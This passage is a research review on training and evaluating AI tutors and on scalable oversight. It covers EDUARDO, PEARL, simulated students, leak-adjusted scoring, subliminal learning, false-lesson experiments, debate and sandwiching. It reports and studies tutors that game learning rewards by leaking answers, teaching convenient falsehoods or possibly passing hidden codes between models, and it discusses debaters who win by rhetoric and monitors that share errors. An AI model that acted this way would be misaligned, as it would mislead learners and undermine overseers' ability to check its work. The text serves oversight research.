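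Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, and 99.8% of them did. A translator could meet that standard while replacing the solver's entire argument. Nobody tested the translations on people. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also shows that the kind of game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations.

These games train a model to write solutions so that a reader can spot any mistakes. A reader who can do that may still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

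### Explanations that have to work for the student

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) used a student's later performance to improve explanations directly. A student model studied examples of a teacher model's decisions with explanations attached, then predicted the teacher's decisions on new examples without explanations. Training adjusted the explanations to make those predictions more accurate. Across three language and image tasks, students who studied the learned explanations predicted the teacher's decisions significantly better than students who studied explanations from earlier methods. A study with people also found that the learned explanations were closer to those a person would give.

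Reinforcement learning can train the teacher in a similar way, but a model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error gets no useful signal until it first succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), from the company Sakana AI, avoids this by giving the teacher both the problem and its solution. The teacher writes an explanation that connects them and is rewarded according to how well a student model understands it. But the explanation can't describe how the teacher found the solution, because the teacher was given it.

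*AgentBrew* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) teaches a weaker model through written notes instead of changing its weights. When the weaker model fails a task, a stronger one reads the failed attempt and writes a note with a rule, the situations it applies to and a few short steps. The weaker model tries the task again with the note. If it succeeds, the note can go into a permanent collection. If it keeps failing, the stronger model revises the note or the system discards it. The weaker model later works on new tasks with the collection but without the stronger model.

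The filter removes advice that is too vague or too advanced for the student, even if it looks sensible to the teacher. In maths tests, a strong teacher's notes helped a weak student more when the teacher had developed them with that student than when it had developed them with a strong student. This is good evidence that a lesson has to fit its learner.

Success on a repeated task is still a weak test of a note. If the student solves a task 30% of the time whatever it reads, and gets three more attempts, a useless note will pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A note that contained the answer would also pass, though Jiang and Huang tell the teacher to write general rules. The filter would be more reliable if it compared many attempts with and without the note on a different task.

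### Tutors that practise on simulated students

Training a tutor to hold a conversation requires a student that responds. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a student model, which attempted each problem before and after the conversation, while a judge model checked for leaked answers. But Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that the student could still see the conversation when it attempted the same problem again, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the student's score was to tell it the answer.

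A penalty can counteract this only if λ is right. If telling raises the student's score by 0.6 and teaching raises it by 0.3, the penalty for telling must exceed 0.3. A penalty that is much too large may make the tutor withhold useful hints as well.

Macina and colleagues changed the test instead. In their method, EDUARDO, the student attempts a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same solution steps. It can see its own side of the conversation, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. The student makes 16 attempts, and if its success rate p has risen, the tutor's basic reward is

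gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

A rise from 25% to 55% gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, since the student has gained 40% of what it could have. Long-winded tutoring reduces the reward. If a judge model finds that the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, the tutor receives a fixed penalty instead of the reward.

A test like this might make the rule against handing over solutions unnecessary. To find out, the researchers removed parts of the method and retrained a tutor with 4 billion parameters.

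| Training method | Student's gain | Conversations in which the tutor hands over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalties for falsehoods or handing over solutions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem instead of a new version | 0.23 | 47% |

The student gained about as much from copying the tutor's solution into its own messages as from working it out. Giving the student the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The comparison comes from one training run per method, so the exact differences are uncertain.

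Training also changed how the tutors taught. In the largest version (27 billion parameters), requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. Nobody had told it to ask for justifications. It also stopped asking students to work independently, presumably because each training conversation covered only one problem and the benefits of independent practice come later. Encouragement stayed at about 2%. This kind of simulated student doesn't get discouraged, so the tutor gained nothing by encouraging it.

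Real pupils would provide a better reward, but training with them would be slow. A ten-minute conversation on each of EDUARDO's 8,671 problems would take more than 1,400 hours of pupils' time, and training usually needs several attempts at each problem. Researchers also can't reset a pupil to try a different lesson, as they can with a model. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts played the students for LearnLM, the Google model from the UK classroom trial. None of these systems used real learners' later scores as its training reward.

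### How closely simulated students resemble people

Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated students with real ones in maths conversations from the Eedi platform. At each point, a model had to produce the student's next message. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 2% to 3% of the time, depending on the prompt. Small models trained on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, the figure was only 19%.

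The models also wrote differently from real pupils, who averaged about four words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven in one set-up. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes" and a simulated one wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports that teachers who had tutored simulated students also complained of uniformly complex language, and that models told to struggle still did well on their tasks. A tutor trained on such students gets little practice with real misconceptions.

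In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real learners. In chess, their simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia-2, an engine that imitates human play, and 23% for GPT-5.4 when told to act as the student. After reading a tutor's advice about a bad move, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 72% of the time.

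The second result doesn't show that the simulators learn as people do. A language model wrote the chess advice after the games, so there is no record of how the real players would have responded to it. The measure counts only how often the simulator reaches the recommended move, so a simulator that always reached it would get a perfect score, even though many real players would not.

Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding it when its advice improved the simulated student's move. Eight competitive players rated the results.

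| Simulated student used in training | Advice with no misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Suited to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 playing the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the student seems to have made the tutor slightly less accurate, but with 74 ratings per tutor, the difference is only three pieces of advice. The improvement from training with StudentSim is much larger. However, the reward used with StudentSim also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for following the intended teaching style, and the reward used with GPT-5.4 had neither. These additions may explain much of the improvement in accuracy and in how well the advice suited the student. Nobody tested whether players who read the advice played better afterwards.

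Simulated students may need to do more than give realistic answers. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if its designers specify what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that current models have trouble reproducing people's emotions, misconceptions and memory. Forgetting is particularly important for training a tutor, because a tutor can't learn to teach lasting skills from a simulated student that is tested right after the lesson and never forgets.

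### Raising the score without teaching

Giving answers away is the most obvious way to exploit a reward for learning, but it can be hard to recognise. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors to teach by asking questions, checks for it by having a judge model read the whole conversation. The judge counts it as a leak if the tutor reveals the answer too early, supplies the key calculations or does the student's main reasoning. General strategies don't count, and neither does a summary after the student has solved the problem.

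Leak-adjusted scoring uses such judgements to separate lessons that gave the answer away from those that did not. It then finds the average gain in each group and averages the two figures with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 lessons leak and raise scores by 45 points, while the other 20 raise them by 5. The ordinary average is 37 points and the adjusted one is 25. A tutor can no longer raise its score just by leaking more often. The 5-point gain is also worth reporting separately because it is the best estimate of what the tutor achieves without leaking. The adjusted score depends on the judge, and a tutor trained against one judge may learn to leak in ways that judge misses.

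A tutor can also teach to the test. EDUARDO's new problems keep the original solution steps, so a student can pass by repeating a procedure it doesn't understand. In the percentages example, a pupil could learn to multiply 1.2 by 0.8 and still not know how to find the original price if the price fell first. Varying the problems more widely would help, but the tutor would get less credit for each useful lesson, which would make training harder.

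The model might also learn a private code, meaning text that improves the simulated student's answers for reasons no person could use. Work on subliminal learning shows that models can influence each other through text that looks meaningless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a student model on the lists. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

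The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that in the open models they studied, it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. A summary on the site Nature Asia adds that the original study tested only simple traits and that the researchers don't know how the signal travels.

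These experiments show that a person can't tell from reading a text what it will teach a model. They don't show that a tutor would invent a code during training, because they changed the student's weights and nobody rewarded the teacher for sending a signal. But if some odd phrase happened to improve a simulated student's answers, a reward based on those answers would reinforce its use.

Macina and colleagues evaluated EDUARDO with a student model from another family. Such a test would expose some codes but not all, because several models can share an interpretation that people don't, as Gemma and Gemini did with "a lack answer".

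### Better scores from a false lesson

Rewarding a model for raising learners' test scores makes the learners more skilled, at least on the kinds of problem in the test, but it does not by itself make the teaching faithful to what the model knows. A useful fiction that raises the score as much as the truth gets the same reward. The fiction will often get more, because it is usually simpler.

Suppose a tutor can teach multiplication by ten in two ways. "Put a zero on the end" is easy to remember, and pupils who learn it get 95% of whole-number questions right but all the decimals wrong, since they write 2.5 × 10 as 2.50. Explaining that every digit moves one place to the left takes longer, and pupils get 85% of both kinds right. If a share f of the test questions are decimals, pupils taught the false rule score 0.95 × (1 − f), which is higher than 0.85 if fewer than about one question in ten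 is a decimal. The training would then favour the false rule even if the tutor knew it was false.

EDUARDO's judge would probably flag this example, because any capable model can handle decimals. But suppose a tutor says that AlphaZero plays the bishop move 9.Bg5 because the bishop stands better on g5. Pupils who believed this might find the move more often in similar positions, which would improve their scores. Neither the judge nor anyone else could mark the reason as false without already knowing why AlphaZero plays the move.

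The answer key can be wrong too. A tutor rewarded for bringing pupils' answers closer to a mistaken key will teach the mistake.

Rewarding learners for predicting the teacher, as *Learning to Scaffold* did, comes closer to faithfulness because the target is what the teacher model actually does. But the reward favours the true account only if the test includes enough cases where a convenient but false account would lead the learner to a wrong prediction. Any maths teacher could supply such cases for decimals, but for an idea that only the machine has, someone would first have to work out where a false account would fail.

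## Checking that people were taught and not persuaded

A tutor may raise test scores by teaching something useful but false, so evaluators have to check separately what its pupils have learned. Well-designed experiments can show whether people gained a skill. It is harder to show that they believe something because it is true, especially when no one knows enough to grade their answers.

### A test protocol

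Each part of the protocol below rules out one way of mistaking something else for teaching, but leaves others open.

| Part | What it detects | What slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before the lesson | Knowledge that learners already had | Gains from getting used to the test |
| Random assignment to groups | Keener or abler people choosing the AI | People dropping out of one group more than another |
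| A group that practises alone | Gains that come from practice and not from the AI | Whether practice itself taught anything |
| Unaided test on new questions | Help that looks like teaching | Skills that fade or work only on familiar questions |
| Transfer test | Procedures that work on only one kind of problem | False rules that also work on the new kind |
| Delayed test | Skills that fade | False beliefs that last |
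| Cases where a false rule and the true one give different answers | Useful fictions | False rules that nobody thought to test |

*StudentBench* had no group that practised alone. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up equations. The experiment compared AI tutoring against practice with a simple correction after each attempt.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a similar protocol for AI tools that help people judge online claims. It also includes a group that does something unrelated. In a hypothetical example, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later judge 70% of new claims correctly on their own, compared with 60% for people who did not practise. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have learned without the tool. If they score 20 points higher with the tool, testing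 them with it would greatly overstate how much it taught them. Trattner calls this "verification on loan". The protocol still needs to be validated.

Dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose half of a group would score 80% on the final test and the other half 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the weaker learners leave before the test, the average rises to 67% even though nobody has learned more. Trattner would therefore report how many people left each group and estimate how much their absence could change the result.

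A delayed test can confirm or reverse the result of an immediate one. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI got higher grades on a programming task than 26 who did not (89% against 69%). On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. The AI users had apparently learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster.

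*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) studied people learning chest compressions with visual and physical guidance. Trainees who had full guidance throughout did slightly better on an immediate test than those whose guidance was gradually withdrawn, but thirty days later the second group did significantly better. Only about two dozen people took part, but an immediate test alone would have favoured the method with the worse long-term results.

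Testers need to deliberately select questions that a false rule and the true one would answer differently. If only 5% of ordinary questions are like this, a random 20-question test has a 36% chance of containing none. For an idea that only a chess program has, researchers could write down the rule that pupils think they have learned, apply it to thousands of positions, and test pupils on those where the rule gives a different move from the program's. This works only if the rule is precise enough to apply.

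### The false-lesson comparison

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by having the same AI teach some people a true claim and others a false one. If 80% accept the true claim and 70% accept the false one, only 10 percentage points of acceptance depend on whether the claim is true.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which, in one part, people judged claims about COVID-19 after GPT-4o had argued for a randomly assigned answer. They then agreed with GPT-4o 84% of the time when its answer was right and 63% when it was wrong (calculated here from the paper's figures), so 21 percentage points of their agreement depended on whether the answer was right.

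The difference was smaller when the AI supported the person's first answer. People kept that answer 90% of the time when it was right and 81% when it was wrong. When the AI opposed their first answer, they switched 75% of the time when the AI was right and 51% when it was wrong. People may examine an argument less carefully when they agree with it. But those who started with the right answer may have known more about the claim, so this breakdown is less reliable than the overall comparison.

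A group that receives only the AI's answer is also useful. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI argued against correct answers that people were, on average, 95% sure of. People changed their answers 42% of the time after a conversation with the AI, and 17% of the time after a one-line message giving the wrong answer. The conversation therefore increased acceptance of a false answer by 25 percentage points.

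The comparison is misleading if the AI doesn't try equally hard on both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own apparent beliefs, at least when another AI was the judge. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 argued against a conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote one. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14 points. Someone who looked only at the change in belief might conclude that people had seen through a false argument, even though the AI hadn't given most of them one.

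The result also depends on how acceptance is measured. In the same experiment with four recent models, people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model. Three of the four models nevertheless changed private beliefs substantially in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public, so the posts don't prove that they understood the evidence.

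When only a machine has the knowledge, the false lesson could teach a made-up concept. Researchers could pick a random direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, select positions where activity along that direction is strong, and have a language model write a lesson about them. One group of players would study that lesson, and a second group would study an equally polished lesson on a real concept. If both groups felt they had learned equally much but only the second got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, that improvement would be evidence of teaching, while the feeling of having learned would come from the presentation.

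Anyone who runs such an experiment has to correct the false lessons afterwards. Jones and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the study involved some deception, and at the end gave them the right answer to every question. Costello and colleagues made the correction in the second conversation, which rebutted the false claims. This duty conflicts with a delayed test, which would leave participants with a false belief for days. Trattner argues that researchers should not postpone a necessary correction to protect a measurement. A delayed test of a false lesson is therefore suitable only for harmless subjects, such as chess openings, and not for medicine.

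### Debate

A learner who hears only one side has to find its weaknesses alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

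Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single AI argues for an answer it was assigned, which is right half the time. This is a form of the false-lesson comparison. If *a* and *b* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, the earlier formula for correct judgements becomes

accuracy = ½ + (a − b)/2

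Judges who accept 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones are right only 55% of the time, and a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) similarly scores supervision methods by how much they favour truth-telling over deception.

Consultancy, in which the adviser is right half the time, is easier to beat than a real adviser, who is usually right more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) told people that a model was right most of the time, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

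*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported the first strong results for AI debate. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges and extended the comparison between debate and consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, to mathematics, coding and other tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's answer was assigned at random.

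Two later experiments used human judges on factual claims. Rahman and colleagues compared consultancy with debate on the COVID-19 claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two figures in the first column of the table are the starting scores of the consultancy and debate groups.

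| Human judges | Without AI | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% / 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% / 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points each time. The last result is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started well below 50%. If the debate had left these judges guessing, their score would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. With about 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (calculated here, not in the paper).

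The table can't show how a wider capability gap affects judges' accuracy. Debaters became more capable from one experiment to the next while accuracy fell, but the tasks changed too. Khan and colleagues used trained judges, questions with clear answers and verified quotations. Carro and colleagues chose their participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

Khan and colleagues tested this more directly with AI judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. But they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found signs of the same pattern with human judges when it compared AI debaters with more skilled human ones. A more capable teacher may therefore be more dangerous alone but more useful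 when facing an equally capable opponent. Khan and colleagues caution that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story to fit its answer.

Estimates for larger capability gaps are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of AI systems in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player is expected to score about 91%, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% with debate and at most 13.5% in three other games. The chances were lower still for stronger systems. Debate also makes some weak AI judges less accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%.

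Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used them. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick might have less effect.

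Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Showing each debate in both orders to different judges would balance this out. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although better judges may be more likely to cite such evidence.

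A judge can reach a correct verdict without learning anything. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing for learning, by asking some people a related question that the debate had not covered. After a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58.4% of such questions right, with an interval from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. The natural next experiment on teaching would have one AI give a lesson, a second AI attack it, and the learner take an unaided test on new cases.

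### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a way to test whether people can get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do. Non-experts work with the model, and then experts who know more than both of them score the result. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. In a first test, people who talked with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people working without it.

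Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a simpler explanation for some of the success. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20 of them. If the model is equally accurate on all the questions, the person gets those 20 right and 56 of the other 80 by deferring. The person's total of 76 beats the model's 70 without requiring any ability to spot the model's mistakes. If the model improves to 95, the person gets 96 the same way, only one more than the model.

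The data fit this explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may also have asked more about the harder questions, but there is little sign that questioning the model exposed its errors.

Sandwiching remains useful where experts exist. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where non-experts guide a model and expert-level supervision is the standard. But when the AI knows more than every expert, nobody can fill the expert's role. Researchers can develop a teaching method on school algebra, where any mathematician can score the result, and hope that it also works for knowledge no person has. In chess, they can score a grandmaster's choices against AlphaZero's, which tests whether the grandmaster has learned to choose as AlphaZero does but not whether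 AlphaZero's choices are right.

### Checks that do not rest on human judgement

Where there is no expert to check what people have learned, their predictions can sometimes be tested against what happens. Suppose an AI teaches engineers why certain alloys crack. The engineers could predict which new alloys will crack, then make them and find out. But good predictions don't guarantee a true explanation. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets quite well for centuries. The test therefore has to use cases where rival explanations predict different results. Jones and colleagues also point out that feedback often comes late or has several possible causes, as when someone follows career advice and doesn't get the job.

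Formal proof gives a much faster answer, but only about the exact statement that the computer checks. As the Navier–Stokes mismatch showed, the explanation that comes with a checked theorem can itself be unchecked. The formal statement can also mistranslate what people meant. One remedy is to have a model translate the original twice and compare the results, but both translations can contain the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that using two different formal languages reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Among pairs of wrong translations of one set of programming tasks, 25.2% of pairs in the same language agreed with each other, compared with 21.9% of pairs in two different languages. On another set, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

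A second AI can also check a lesson. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the same model and one by a different model caught more planted errors than two reviews by the same model. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. The best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) were close to the second case, with the best jury of three right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge right 89.55% of the time.

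This problem may get worse as models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were especially similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. For teaching, the most serious shared error may be a shared idea of what people find convincing. Ten reviewers that behave like the human simulator would all approve an explanation that sounds right to people, regardless of the first AI's real reasons.

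Researchers have to look inside an AI to find out whether a taught concept drives its own behaviour. They searched for concept vectors in AlphaZero by looking for patterns that accompany its preferred lines of play, but a pattern can accompany a choice without causing it. A stronger test would suppress the vector while the program chooses a move. If the concept leads AlphaZero to play 9.Bg5, suppressing it should often make the program choose something else, such as 9.Be3, while suppressing a random direction of the same size should have less effect. Researchers could also ask the pupils to predict which of AlphaZero's moves will change when the concept is suppressed. Pupils who have learned the real concept should be able to do this, and do it better than those who have learned a plausible substitute. This would combine counterfactual simulatability with an intervention that doesn't depend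 on the AI's account of itself.

Such a test needs access to the network's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. The results can also mislead. Suppressing a vector may disturb other concepts that share the same units, so the AI's moves change for unrelated reasons. Or the network may represent the concept in several places, so suppressing one of them changes nothing. Even a clear result would show only that the pattern affects the AI's choice. People would still have to establish that the lesson describes that pattern accurately. They can test this only on cases where a different description would lead to a different prediction.
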